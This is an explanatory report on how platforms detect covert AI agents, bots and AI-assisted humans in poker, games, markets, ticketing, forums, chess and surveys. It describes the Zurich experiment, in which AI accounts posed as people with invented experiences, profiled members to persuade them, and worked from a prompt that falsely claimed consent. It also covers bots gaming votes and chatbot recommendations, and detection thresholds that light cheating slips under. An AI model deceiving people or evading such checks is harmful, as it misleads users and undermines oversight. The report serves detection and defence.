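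Some delivery workers plan for bans in this way. The Conversation quotes an undocumented courier in England who was constantly looking for new accounts to rent in case his current ones stopped working. Fortune (2025) reports that the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 80 Facebook groups for trading driver accounts, with as many as 800,000 members. Rentals started at $65, which is far more than a Reddit account costs but little compared with the income from regular work.

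The perceived risk matters as well as the real one. Lauritzen and Solheim cite an estimate that punishment deters people only if they believe it is at least 30% certain. Under the formula's original assumptions, an agent reaches that risk after 30 sessions, or about 600 with handover. Athletes can't replace their careers, yet *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* reports that only 40% of those tested within the past year regarded the risk of selection as a deterrent. An operator with thousands of disposable accounts has less reason to worry about any one of them.

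A platform can increase the loss by holding back earnings. Suppose an account earns $1 per session and the platform pays out after 200 sessions, but only if the account has passed every check. An agent would collect an average of $18 of its $200 if it faced the checks alone, and $177 if a person answered 95% of them. An honest user who faced four checks would have a 3.9% chance of losing the whole $200 through a false positive, so the platform would need a reliable appeal process before it kept anyone's money.

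## Examining account records in games, markets and forums

A spot check tests an account at one moment, but most platforms also keep a record of everything the account has done, including when it logged in, what it played, bought or wrote, which other accounts it dealt with and where its money went. An operator can pass a selfie check by picking up his phone for ten seconds, but he can't change the account's past activity.

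Some clues appear only over weeks or months. An account that posts around the clock for a week probably has software or several people behind it. If its spelling, sentence length and favourite phrases all change in the same week, the owner may have sold it or handed it to an AI agent, but they may also have started using a grammar checker. A member who claims to be a nurse in one thread and a lawyer in another has probably made up at least one of those jobs.

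### Linking accounts to one another

Records become much more useful when an investigator compares accounts. She typically starts with one suspicious account, looks for others that share something unusual with it, then repeats the search for each account she finds. A dense cluster in the resulting network may belong to a single operator.

| What the accounts share | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
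|---|---|---|
| A device or browser fingerprint | One computer runs them all | Siblings, a library, identical office laptops |
| A card, wallet or bank account | One owner funds them or collects the proceeds | A couple with a joint account |
| The same working hours | One team or one scheduling program | People with similar jobs in one time zone |
| Repeated choices or phrases | One program or model | Players who took the same course, or people who use the same chatbot |
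| Transfers to the same account | Earnings end up in one place | A guild or club that pools its items |

A shared feature is stronger evidence that two accounts are linked when the feature is rare. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a feature, such as an uncommon phone model. A platform with 10,000 accounts has about 50 million possible pairs, so around 50,000 pairs would match by chance. Requiring matches on three independent features, each this rare, would reduce the expected number of chance matches to 0.05. But features are often not independent. Two flatmates, for example, may share a network address, a games console and a sleep schedule.

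Following links from account to account can also put strangers' accounts in the same cluster. One account may share a computer with a second, which shares a payment card with a third, and after a few more steps the cluster may include many unrelated people at the same university. Investigators therefore need to give less weight to links that run through a campus network or an internet café.

A group is easier to find than a lone careful account partly because one mistake can expose all of its members. A detector that catches only 20% of agents would still flag at least one account in a group of 30 more than 99% of the time, if its errors were independent. In practice the figure would be lower, since accounts that run the same program tend to pass or fail together. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would also have a 26% chance of flagging at least one of 30 honest students in the same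 hall of residence. A link to a flagged account is therefore a reason to review an account, but not to ban it.

Groups of accounts also supply more data. An odd habit that might be chance in one account's 500 moves is much clearer across 50 accounts with 25,000 moves between them. An operator can try to hide the links between accounts by giving each its own device, card, network address and schedule, but that costs money for every account. Someone who runs a single agent on his own computer, with his own card, has no links to hide, so the investigator can judge only the account's behaviour.

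### Poker rings and identical decisions

Online poker suits this kind of analysis because the site records every card, bet and pause, and because money changes hands. The best-known bot operation began with a group of Russian students. According to Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World’s Best Poker Bots* (2024), they built a program called "the brain", which beat entries from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Alberta at a computer poker contest in 2012 and 2013. They then let partners run it for a share of the winnings, and poker players came to know the business as Bot Farm Corporation. The brain is a specialised game-playing program, not a language model, but an account it plays is still a covert agent if it poses as a person.

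Franchising made the operation larger, but it also made accounts with different owners, computers and bank details play alike. Similar play therefore shows that accounts use the same program, but not necessarily that they have the same owner.

A good poker program varies its actions at random. With a certain hand it might raise 30% of the time and call 70%, so two copies will often play the same cards differently. Over thousands of hands their frequencies converge, so investigators compare how often accounts take each action. Suppose a program chooses to play 24% of the hands it receives. After 10,000 hands, chance alone would typically move an account's measured figure by only about 0.4 percentage points in either direction. If twenty accounts are all within a point of each other on this measure and on dozens of others, they very likely run the same program.

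Strong human players also resemble each other, because many of them study with the same training software. A shared odd habit is therefore better evidence than shared good play. If thirty accounts all bet 61% of the pot where people usually bet half or two thirds, or all make the same mistake with a rare combination of cards, the similarity is hard to explain by shared training.

Timing has exposed bot farms even when their accounts were not active around the clock. SEON, a company that sells fraud detection, analysed leaked data on one farm from August 2020 and found that its accounts kept weekday office hours. A single account that plays from nine to five looks more human than one that plays day and night. But when many accounts keep those hours, employees seem to be running them, especially in a game that most people play in the evening.

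Players have often noticed bots before the sites acted. Bloomberg reporter Kit Chellel says that customers of sites where the brain played complained about losing over and over "in robotic fashion". *WPT Global Poker Bot Controversy* (Brzozowski, 2025) describes a player who spent four months identifying more than 130 suspected bots on WPT Global and sending the site evidence. The site banned many of them and confiscated their funds. It paid him a reward of roughly $500, or about $3.85 per bot, but didn't reimburse his losses.

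The largest recent accusation concerns QQPK, a poker site licensed on Anjouan, an island in the Comoros. *QQPK Poker Bot Claims* (Mullan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 an anonymous analyst reviewed 24 million hands, named 11,469 suspected bot accounts, and said that bots had played over 70% of the hands. If the 70% counts every hand with at least one bot at a six-player table, and bots choose their seats at random, they would need to fill only about 18% of the seats to reach that figure. QQPK banned accounts and set aside $300,000.

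Sites find some rings themselves. In 2019 partypoker closed 277 accounts and returned $735,000 to players. Payment Expert's *Firm but fair partypoker terminates 277 bot accounts* (2019) reports that former professional players had trained the site's fraud team to recognise suspicious patterns of play. In 2023 888poker closed 161 accounts and refunded $362,893 to 4,068 customers (Pilkington 2026, *Latest Gambling News*), an average of $89 each. In January 2026 Martin Zamani exposed another farm in a social media post, and European Business Magazine reports that an unnamed site banned 98 accounts within hours.

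| Case | Who found the accounts | Accounts | Money for players | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| partypoker, 2019 | The site's fraud team | 277 closed | $735,000 returned | $2,650 |
| 888poker, 2023 | The site | 161 closed | $362,893 returned | $2,250 |
| Unnamed site, January 2026 | A public accusation | 98 banned | $156,446 returned | $1,600 |
| QQPK, October 2026 | An anonymous analyst | 11,469 named | $300,000 set aside | $26 |

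A site can work out refunds from the same hand records, since they show who lost to which account. But the refund totals don't show how much the bots won. If an operator has already withdrawn his winnings, the site must either pay victims from its own funds or return only what is left in the accounts. WPT Global told players that refunds usually take more than three months.

Outside investigators also get things wrong. A player gave Americas Cardroom a list of 368 suspected bots and alleged that a farm had taken nearly $10 million. The site's chief executive, Phil Nagy, replied that it had cleared more than half of the accounts, according to the website of the poker app Pokerrrr. If the site was right, the list's precision was below 50%. The site had an interest in finding few bots, but it also had device and payment records that the player couldn't see. It could have supported its finding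 by publishing the evidence, though that might have helped bot operators.

A site can publish some of its findings without revealing its detection method. In 2019, after a vote, Americas Cardroom adopted a reimbursement policy and published the names of eight disabled accounts, along with the players it had refunded and the amounts (ACR Rep (2019), in *Important annoucnement from WPN*). Players could check their own records against the site's findings. But if a player was wrongly accused, publishing the name makes the mistake worse.

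The company that holds the records may not want to look at them. Customers leave when tables are empty, and Chellel found that some private poker clubs invited bots to keep games running at quiet hours. The makers of the brain started a company, Deeplay, to supply such "liquidity bots". If the players don't know, the bots are covert agents operating with the platform's help, and a ban on bots won't stop them.

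### Farms that collect game items

In item-farming games, item transfers are often better evidence of farming than gameplay is. A farmer runs many accounts that repeat a simple task to earn items, then usually moves the items to a few accounts for sale, because selling from hundreds of accounts is slow. An investigator can start from a large seller and trace the items back to the accounts that earned them. Genuine players also give items away, but they rarely do so every day, to the same stranger, for nothing in return.

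Valve's shooting game Counter-Strike 2 rewards play with points that players can exchange for weapon decorations and other tradable items. Farmers used scripted bots to collect experience and reward points, then bought new cases and collections as soon as they came out, which pushed prices down. Other players could see the bots because they filled whole matches, particularly on African and Australian servers.

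Valve's mass bans removed 30% to 90% of the accounts in some farms and none in others. bo3.gg's *Valve Cracks Down on Armory Bot Farms and XP Farmers* suggests that Valve chose the accounts by hand, since farmers could see no pattern. Valve may instead have linked only some of the accounts in each farm. A company may also delay bans and carry them out together so that operators can't tell which action gave them away, but the farms keep earning in the meantime.

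### Trading and prediction markets

On an exchange, where software may place orders, an investigator needs to show what the orders did and who owned the accounts.

One forbidden practice is spoofing, which US law defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the trade takes place. A trader who wants to buy cheaply might post large sell orders, wait for the price to fall, buy, and then cancel the sell orders. A single cancelled order doesn't prove intent, since legitimate traders' programs also cancel most of their orders, so investigators have to infer it from a repeated pattern. In 2015 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of using a program to place large sell orders on one day in 2010, change or replace them more than 19,000 times in a little over two hours, and then cancel them unfilled. He pleaded guilty to spoofing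 and wire fraud in 2016.

Wash trading, in which an owner trades with himself, is also forbidden. A regulated exchange that has verified its customers can compare the owners of the accounts on each side of a trade, although a manipulator may trade through companies or friends. Crypto markets are harder to police, because a wallet has no name attached and one person can create thousands. In 2024 the FBI had a crypto token created to catch firms that sold fake trading as a service, and prosecutors charged three of them.

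Outsiders can look for the same thing in public trading records. Polymarket, a prediction market for elections, sport and other events, records its trades on a blockchain. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Sirolly, Ma and colleagues at Columbia University (2025) looked for wallets that traded mostly with other suspicious wallets, and adjusted each wallet's score as its trading partners' scores changed. They estimated that about a quarter of Polymarket's trading volume over three years was probably wash trading. Nobody could check who owned the wallets, so the study's recall and precision are unknown.

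This method finds groups whose members trade with each other. It wouldn't detect a lone agent that places ordinary bets with its owner's money, and such an agent wouldn't break any rules on most venues.

### Ticket sales and freelance work

Ticket sellers and hiring platforms limit who can act and how often. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 makes it illegal to get around security measures that a ticket seller uses to enforce purchase limits, or to knowingly resell tickets obtained this way. The Act covers this evasion whether or not a program makes the purchase, so evidence that many accounts belong to one buyer is central to these cases.

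The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought its first cases under the Act in January 2021, against three ticket brokers in New York. It accused them of using automated software, concealed network addresses and hundreds of accounts and credit cards. The judgments came to more than $31 million, but the brokers had to pay only $3.7 million because they couldn't afford the rest.

In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland. The FTC said the company used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert, which had a limit of six tickets per buyer. That is an average of 5.6 tickets per account, so most of the accounts would have looked normal individually, and the violation appears only when someone adds up their purchases. According to the FTC, the company also used thousands of card numbers and equipment for receiving verification codes on many phone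 numbers. The company denied using bots.

The FTC then sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, in September 2025. Its complaint cites an internal review that found five brokers controlled 6,345 Ticketmaster accounts, which held 246,407 tickets. If the figures are right, Ticketmaster had already linked the accounts and only had to decide what to do about them. The FTC argues that the company profited from resale fees, while Live Nation disputes the accusations. As with the poker clubs, the party with the best records may also earn money from the accounts it is supposed to close.

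Hiring platforms face a similar problem with people who work under false identities. An employer sees one worker with a plausible CV, but a platform or payroll company can notice that thirty workers in different states are paid through the same account, or that their laptops all went to one address. In July 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for hosting a laptop farm. The Justice Department said she had helped North Korean workers use 68 stolen identities to get jobs at more than 300 US companies. Investigators seized more than 90 laptops from her home.

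In another case, a Ukrainian man, Oleksandr Didenko, ran a website that sold and rented accounts on freelance platforms. US prosecutors said he managed as many as 871 identities and supplied accounts on three such platforms. He pleaded guilty in November 2025.

Each of the rented accounts might have passed an identity check, because a real person had opened many of them. The links through payments, addresses and computers remained after any check. They showed that the named person wasn't doing the work, but not that an AI was. A freelancer who delivers an agent's work under his own name leaves no such links, and whether he breaks a rule depends on what he promised the client. Honest freelancers can also look linked, for instance if they share an office or work for an agency that collects their fees.

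### The Zurich experiment

Forum records contain more text and votes than game or market records, and less financial data. The University of Zurich experiment on r/changemyview is the best-documented test of whether members notice covert agents in ordinary discussion, because the researchers knew which accounts were theirs. Their draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers comments left on 1,061 posts over four months from November 2024.

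The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three versions of the system. For every reply, the system wrote 16 candidates, and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the winner before a semi-automated account published it. The researchers measured persuasion by the "delta", a mark that a post's author gives to a comment that changed their mind.

| Version | What the models had to work with | Share of comments that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
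|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | The post | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised | The post and the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed from past posts | 18% | 13–25% |
| Community-aligned | The post, with a model trained on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary members | – | 3% | 2–3% |

The comparison probably favours the AI somewhat. The researchers dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts (55%) because they were later deleted, which could bias the result if posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete. The Decoder reports that the accounts received 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7%, but this total includes comments the draft didn't analyse. Each AI comment was also the best of 16 attempts, and many drew on invented experience, whereas the human average includes hasty one-line replies.

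According to the draft, members never raised concerns that AI had written the comments. The accounts earned more than 10,000 karma, Reddit's measure of reputation. Karma and a long history of well-received posts are therefore poor evidence that an account is human, even though forums such as r/opensource use account history to decide who may post.

But members' silence is weaker evidence than it seems. The forum's rules tell members to contact the moderators instead of accusing each other of using AI, so some may have been suspicious and kept it to themselves. Members also had little reason to look, and each usually saw one comment from an account rather than its whole history. The experiment shows that the comments didn't provoke public suspicion in normal use, which is what matters to someone running a covert agent, but an attentive reader who compared the accounts might still have found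 evidence of AI use.

Reddit's software was better at detecting the accounts than its members were. Its spam filters eventually "shadowbanned" 21 of the 34 accounts, hiding their posts without telling the owner, according to 404 Media's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*. That is a recall of 62%, though the filters may have reacted to new accounts posting in an unusual pattern rather than to AI. But Reddit's chief legal officer said the company didn't know about the experiment until afterwards, according to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. Apparently nobody had connected the 21 accounts to each other or used them to find the other 13.

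The main ethical objection was that members had not agreed to take part. According to The Decoder, the instructions to the model falsely stated that users had given informed consent. The researchers contacted the moderators only after collecting the data, and admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025)). Moderators objected in particular to the false identities and to the system's profiling of members to persuade them. They also said the researchers had added personalisation without another ethics review.

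The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that the subject was important and that they had checked every comment for harm. The university's ethics commission issued a formal warning but judged the risks minimal and declined to block publication. The researchers later decided not to publish.

The researchers' point about disclosure is partly valid, because a study can't measure whether people notice an agent if they have been told where it is. But it doesn't explain why the researchers couldn't ask the moderators, who had worked with more than a dozen research teams. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. That method can compare arguments without deceiving anyone, but it can't test detection in live discussion. One account argued for killing people born with severe disabilities,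 so the human review was either hurried or very permissive.

The harm may also extend beyond the people who replied to the accounts. Sarah Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust.

### Digg's shutdown

Kevin Rose, the founder of Digg, and Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, relaunched Digg, a link-sharing site that once rivalled Reddit. In March 2026, a little over a year after they announced the comeback, the company cut its staff to a small core and closed the site to visitors. Digg's *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* blames an "unprecedented bot problem". Spammers arrived within hours of the test version's launch because Google still gave weight to links from Digg, so posting a link there could raise a website in search results.

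The damage was mostly to votes, which Digg used to rank links. Digg's chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said in a statement quoted by Reuters that a site that can't trust its votes and comments has "lost the foundation a community platform is built on". An agent can manipulate votes without posting anything, so a moderator who reads posts won't find it.

Analysing records is harder for a new platform. All its accounts are new, so it can't compare an account's current behaviour with its past behaviour or give more weight to long-standing members. It also has few honest votes to outnumber the fake ones. A thousand fake votes would matter far less on Reddit than on a site with a few thousand active users.

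Digg blamed its failure on bots, but also on its difficulty in finding a market against established competitors. It was laying off staff and may have preferred to emphasise an outside attack. In its letter, Digg called bots an internet-wide problem that hit it harder because "trust is the product", 9to5Mac reports.

### Reddit's spam detection

Reddit has much longer records. In July 2026 it announced that it was using language models to find coordinated promotion that its older systems had missed. A keyword filter can catch fifty copies of one advertisement, but a language model can also detect when fifty differently worded comments all steer readers towards the same product. Reddit combines this with signals from account creation so that it can stop some spammers before they post.

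Reddit said its improved systems caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026, and that users saw 20% less spam. *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (The Star, 2026) reports the 20% drop as relative to a year earlier, but *Reddit to combat AI with more AI* (Chen, 2026) reports it as relative to the previous quarter. A 20% drop would be much more impressive over three months than over a year.

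Reddit also revokes nearly two million inauthentic votes and blocks up to 23 million views of spam a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21 Huffman reveals 23 million spam views blocked daily*. The number of blocked views is partly an estimate because it counts views that would have happened if Reddit had left the posts up. *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026) gives the same total.

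None of these figures measures the number of covert agents. Spam includes posts that people write by hand, but it doesn't include posts by an agent that argues about history without selling anything. The figures also leave out honest posts that the system removed by mistake. More removals can mean more spam or better detection. Reddit says the rise came mainly from better detection. The drop in exposure makes that plausible, but Reddit also has to estimate how much spam users still see.

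Many of the accounts promote products in the hope that chatbots will repeat the recommendation, because companies such as OpenAI and Google use Reddit's content. The founder of one marketing service posted screenshots of bot-controlled accounts replying all over Reddit, according to 404 Media's *AI is poisoning Reddit to promote products and game Google*. Shanzila Ahmed, whose company ReachLLM creates posts for brands, told Bloomberg that ChatGPT had cited some within a day. Reddit later removed some of the same posts, but removal may be too late if a chatbot has already read them. Ahmed keeps publishing so that new posts replace those removed.

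### What volunteer moderators do

Volunteer moderators still do much of this work on Reddit, and made more than 52% of post and comment removals in the second half of 2025. They know their subject and their regular members, so they can notice that an expert's answer is subtly wrong or that a newcomer praises one brand in every thread. But they can't see the devices, network addresses and payment details that connect accounts. Reddit's staff have much of that data but can't know every community. Moderators can also be promoters themselves. Some of Ahmed's customers started their own communities, which they moderated and used to promote their products.

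In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) describes the work from her experience as a moderator of r/AskHistorians, a forum where experts answer questions about history. The forum removes any answer that isn't thorough. Reddit's voting system favours early answers, and a model can produce a long one in seconds, while a historian may need an evening. Moderators, who used to judge only whether an author knew the subject, now also have to judge whether a person wrote the answer, which leaves less time for their other work.

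Members' accusations are of limited help in finding bots. Gilbert reports that members increasingly accuse each other of using AI but rarely accuse the forum's actual bots. Many of the accused are real experts, and one was a famous historian who had contributed for years. People still learning English, especially from former Commonwealth countries, and people with disabilities are accused more often than others. This suggests that public suspicion has low precision and low recall, at least on that forum, so Reddit should give little weight to comments calling an account a bot when it decides whom to ask for human verification.

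r/AskHistorians removes public accusations, much as r/changemyview forbids them. This protects honest members, but it only works well if people can report their suspicions privately and moderators have time to read the reports. Moderators make the same mistakes themselves. Gilbert says her team has banned real people whom it took for bots, and that some members left after a false accusation even though the forum has an appeals system.

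An account's record can help in an appeal. For example, a historian can point to answers she wrote before ChatGPT existed, and a moderator can compare their style with that of the disputed answer. A student who joined last week has no earlier answers to compare. Trusting old accounts too much also rewards people who buy them.

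## People who use AI help

A person who takes some of her words or moves from an AI is harder to catch than a covert agent, because almost everything a platform can check about her is genuine. She uses her own passport and laptop, and she responds herself when the platform asks for a selfie or a phone call. The AI makes only some of the decisions, and she enters those by hand.

Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development hid white text in a survey question as a trap for AI in one of their online studies, as they recount in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*. Sixteen participants gave answers containing the planted word, "hazelnut". Only two of them had a low score on Google's reCAPTCHA v3, which rates how human a visitor's behaviour looks. The other 14 may well have been people who pasted the question into a chatbot,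 in which case their high scores were correct.

### From spelling correction to copying every move

AI help comes in degrees, and there is no natural point at which the work stops being the person's own.

| What the AI does | What the person still does | Who is likely to object |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | Writes the text | Hardly anyone |
| Translates or rewords | Decides what to say | Forums that ban all AI text, researchers who study how people write |
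| Suggests an argument, an answer or a move now and then | Decides when to ask and whether to accept | Opponents in ranked games, survey researchers |
| Supplies every answer or move | Copies it | Anyone who expected a human decision |

The amount of help is a poor guide to its effect, since two moves can decide a game of chess, while changing two words in a long forum post seldom alters its meaning. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) found that in simulated games between equally matched chess programs, one well-chosen move from a much stronger program raised a side's average score (1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw) from 0.51 to 0.71, and two such moves raised it to 0.82.

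### Comparing a player's moves with an engine's

Chess offers the best evidence on how well a platform can detect partial help, because chess programs, called engines, are strong enough to judge every human move. Counting how often a player chose the engine's top-ranked move isn't enough, since people often find that move themselves. *Prof. Regan's statistical system explained* (Regan, 2025) gives an expected match rate of about 50% for a strong amateur rated near 2100. The rate rises only from 39% at a rating of 1400 to 61% at 2800, the level of the world's best players.

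Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, developed a method that asks whether a player matched the engine more often than someone of the same strength would have done in the same positions. It has four main steps:

1. An engine scores the available moves in each position.
2. A model uses the player's rating to estimate how likely a player of that strength is to choose each move. If one move is obviously best, the probability of matching the engine is high. If five moves are almost equally good, it is much lower.
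3. Adding up the probabilities of the engine's first choice gives the expected number of matches.
4. The analyst subtracts this from the actual number and divides by the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance difference. The result is a z-score.

In symbols, following Turk and Polson (2026), in *Chess Signatures of Play*, the score is

*z* = (*M* − Σ*r*ᵢ) ÷ √(Σ*r*ᵢ(1 − *r*ᵢ))

where *M* is the number of matches and *r*ᵢ is the probability that an honest player of that strength would match the engine in position *i*. A score of 0 means that the player did exactly as expected. By chance alone, an honest player would score 3 or more about once in 740 performances and 5 or more about once in 3.5 million.

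Regan combines this with two other tests. One also gives credit for moves that the engine rates as equal to its first choice, and the other measures how much worse the player's moves were than the best ones. FIDE, the international chess federation, names his method in its *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) as the only one it had approved when they took effect. A player with a combined score above 5.00 in person or 4.25 online is presumed to have cheated, and has to rebut that presumption if FIDE opens a case. A score of 2.50 can support an accusation if there is other evidence.

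The full analysis takes hours per game, so Regan first runs a quicker screening test that compares players with the average for their rating. Many high screening scores have innocent explanations. Regan says the full test most often shows that the player faced unusually clear-cut positions, where anyone would have matched the engine more often.

### How much copying shows up, and how soon

Suppose a player rated about 2100 plays a 38-move game. Regan's screening normally skips the first eight moves, which players often know by heart, so 30 remain. If the player has a 50% chance of matching the engine on each, the expected number of matches is 15 and the standard deviation is √(30 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 2.74. A player who copies all 30 moves from the engine gets 15 more matches than expected, for a z-score of 15 ÷ 2.74, or about 5.5.

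If he takes only two moves a game from the engine, on average he would have found one of them himself, so the help adds one match per game. After *n* games he has *n* extra matches, but the standard deviation has grown to 2.74√*n*, so his z-score is √*n* ÷ 2.74. It reaches 5 after about 188 games, or 21 tournaments of nine rounds each.

| Engine moves per game | Extra matches per game | z-score after one game | Games to reach 4.25 (online) | Games to reach 5.00 (in person) |
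|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 5.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 1.8 | 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 22 | 30 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.4 | 136 | 188 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 542 | 750 |

Halving the help quadruples the number of games an investigator needs. The table assumes a player would have found half of the engine's moves anyway. If he would have found neither of the two moves himself, the help adds two matching moves per game, and 47 games are enough.

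A player's decisions within a game aren't fully independent, so Regan (2022), in *Statistical Chess Cheating Detection*, lowers the scores by 10% to 15%. With this adjustment, the player who copied every move scores between 4.7 and 4.9 after one game, which is still enough online but not in person. The player who took two moves a game needs between 232 and 260 games to reach 5.

### What a high score is worth

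The odds that a player with a high z-score cheated depend on how common cheating is, not just on how rarely honest players score that high. An honest player reaches a z-score of 4 about once in 30,000 performances. Regan (2024), in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, estimates that 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person, and 1 in 50 to 1 in 200 cheat online. If 1 in 10,000 players cheats, a score of 4 gives odds of only about 3 to 1 that the player cheated. If 1 in 50 does, Regan puts the odds at 600 to 1, because 30,000 players would include 600 cheaters and one honest player who reached 4 by luck.

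The calculation for online chess counts all 600 cheats, although many would never reach 4. If the scores are well calibrated, about 1 in 30,000 honest players will reach 4, however many cheats the test misses. The odds therefore fall to 60 to 1 if one cheat in ten reaches 4, and to 6 to 1 if only one in a hundred does. Regan argues in his 2022 slides that the missed cheats make no difference, because a less sensitive test would also give fewer honest players such a score, but with calibrated scores the threshold fixes the rate for honest players. Light help produces few high scores, so on a site where most cheats get help with only a move or two, a high score is weaker evidence than Regan's figure suggests.

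The method also relies on an up-to-date rating for the player. During the pandemic, official ratings stayed the same while many children kept improving, so an honest 12-year-old could play far above her rating. Regan says his main scientific role in that period was estimating the real strength of such players.

Online platforms can also use clicks, the timing of moves and switches to another window as evidence. If the scores for move quality and behaviour are independent and carry equal weight, Regan adds them and divides by √2, so two scores of 3.5 become 4.95. But the two scores may not be independent, because an honest player who slows down and concentrates for an important game could raise both.

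Turk and Polson propose looking at the order of a player's good moves as well as their number. An honest player usually makes more mistakes when a position becomes difficult, whereas someone using an engine may become more accurate just afterwards. Two players can therefore have the same overall match rate and z-score but differ in this pattern. Turk and Polson's test also adds evidence after every game and limits the chance of ever flagging an honest player, however often an official checks the result.

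Turk and Polson tested the idea on simulated matches of up to 60 games and set the limit on false flags at 1%. The detector flagged 98% of players with blatant help, typically after 14 games. It flagged 46% of those with moderate help, almost none of those with subtle help, and none of the 400 honest players. However, the researchers built the simulated cheats to show the pattern that the detector measures, and real cheats may not show it. A 1% limit would also be too loose for a large site, where a million honest players could produce up to 10,000 false flags.

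### Chess.com's closures and the Titled Tuesday estimate

Chess.com has published many figures on cheating, all of them its own. In 2025, its news writer TarjeiJS reported in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures* that the company was closing over 100,000 accounts a month, or 0.3% of its monthly active users, for breaking its fair play rules. Algorithms handled 85% of the accounts automatically. Nearly 40% were no more than two weeks old, and the median account had played 52 games.

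In January 2026 the company closed 152,000 accounts, or 0.52% of active users (*Fair Play Update*, January 2026). In March it closed 130,000, including 18 that belonged to players with titles such as grandmaster (*Fair Play Update*, 2026). A higher share of closed accounts could reflect more cheating or better detection. The totals also don't show how many accounts were played by people copying a program's moves and how many by a program running unattended.

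A median of 52 games suggests that Chess.com mostly catches heavy copying. In the worked example, someone who takes two engine moves a game would have to play 136 games to reach even the online threshold. Chess.com examines more than 100 features of an account's play, so it can probably do better than a simple count of matches. But it has the same difficulty with players who rarely use the engine.

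False positives are hard to estimate from appeals. *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com* reports that in the first three months of 2025, Chess.com closed about 314,000 accounts, reviewed about 28,000 appeals and granted 0.2% of them, or roughly 56. The low rate could mean that the company made very few mistakes or that honest players had no way to prove a good move was their own.

The most informative figures concern Titled Tuesday, an online prize event for titled players. *Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday*, by TarjeiJS, describes a company study that used a statistical model to identify players who did better than expected at least once between March 2023 and March 2024.

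| Titled Tuesday players | Number | Share later closed for cheating there | Approximate number closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overperformed at least once | 674 | 3.6% | 24 |
| Never overperformed | 3,666 | 0.7% | 26 |

Players who overperformed were about five times as likely to lose their accounts, so unusually good results are some evidence of cheating. But overperformance would be a very poor reason to ban anyone. If closures are taken as correct, only 3.6% of the players who overperformed were cheating, and banning them would have missed about half of the players whose accounts the company eventually closed.

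The study estimated that, in almost every event, fewer than 2% of participants cheated. The estimate is based on how many more players overperformed than chance would explain. It probably misses some players who used AI help for only a move or two, because they can still finish about where the model predicted.

### Advice during a poker hand

Poker players can get similar help from solvers, programs that calculate a strategy that is very hard to beat. Many strong players study with a solver between sessions. Poker sites generally allow this, but they generally forbid consulting a solver during a hand, which is called "real-time assistance".

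Regan's method doesn't transfer easily to poker. Good players deliberately vary their actions, so there is often no single best move to match. Poker also has no equivalent of a chess rating for predicting an honest player's choices, and luck makes winnings a poor measure of skill over short periods. Players who have studied with a solver will choose many of its actions from memory.

An investigator can learn more from rare situations, which few people have memorised. Suppose strong honest players choose one of the solver's recommended actions in 80% of such situations. A player who takes the solver's advice every time would reach a z-score of 5 after 100 of these decisions. One who takes it a tenth of the time would need 10,000 decisions to reach the same score. If such a situation comes up once in 50 hands, the first player would have to play 5,000 hands and the second 500,000. The percentages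 are invented, but as in chess, detecting a player who uses a tenth as much help takes a hundred times as many decisions.

Unlike outside investigators, a poker site can see the cards that players fold, so it can judge every decision. But if a lone player uses a solver on a second computer, the site has only that player's hands to analyse. It can't pool hands across accounts, as it can with a ring of bots that all run the same program.

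### AI help in paid surveys

Survey platforms have a different problem, because most questions have no correct answer to compare with an engine's. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, released in July 2026, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people in the United States about drones and privacy. They recruited 150 through Prolific and 100 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks. They suspected AI help if a participant admitted using AI, pasted at least once for every open question, or both copied a passage from the survey and pasted in outside text.

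| Version of the survey | Platform | Participants | Suspected AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 5 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Longer, 10 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Standard, 5 minutes | Mechanical Turk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Copying and pasting blocked | Mechanical Turk | 51 | At least 27.5%, from manual review |

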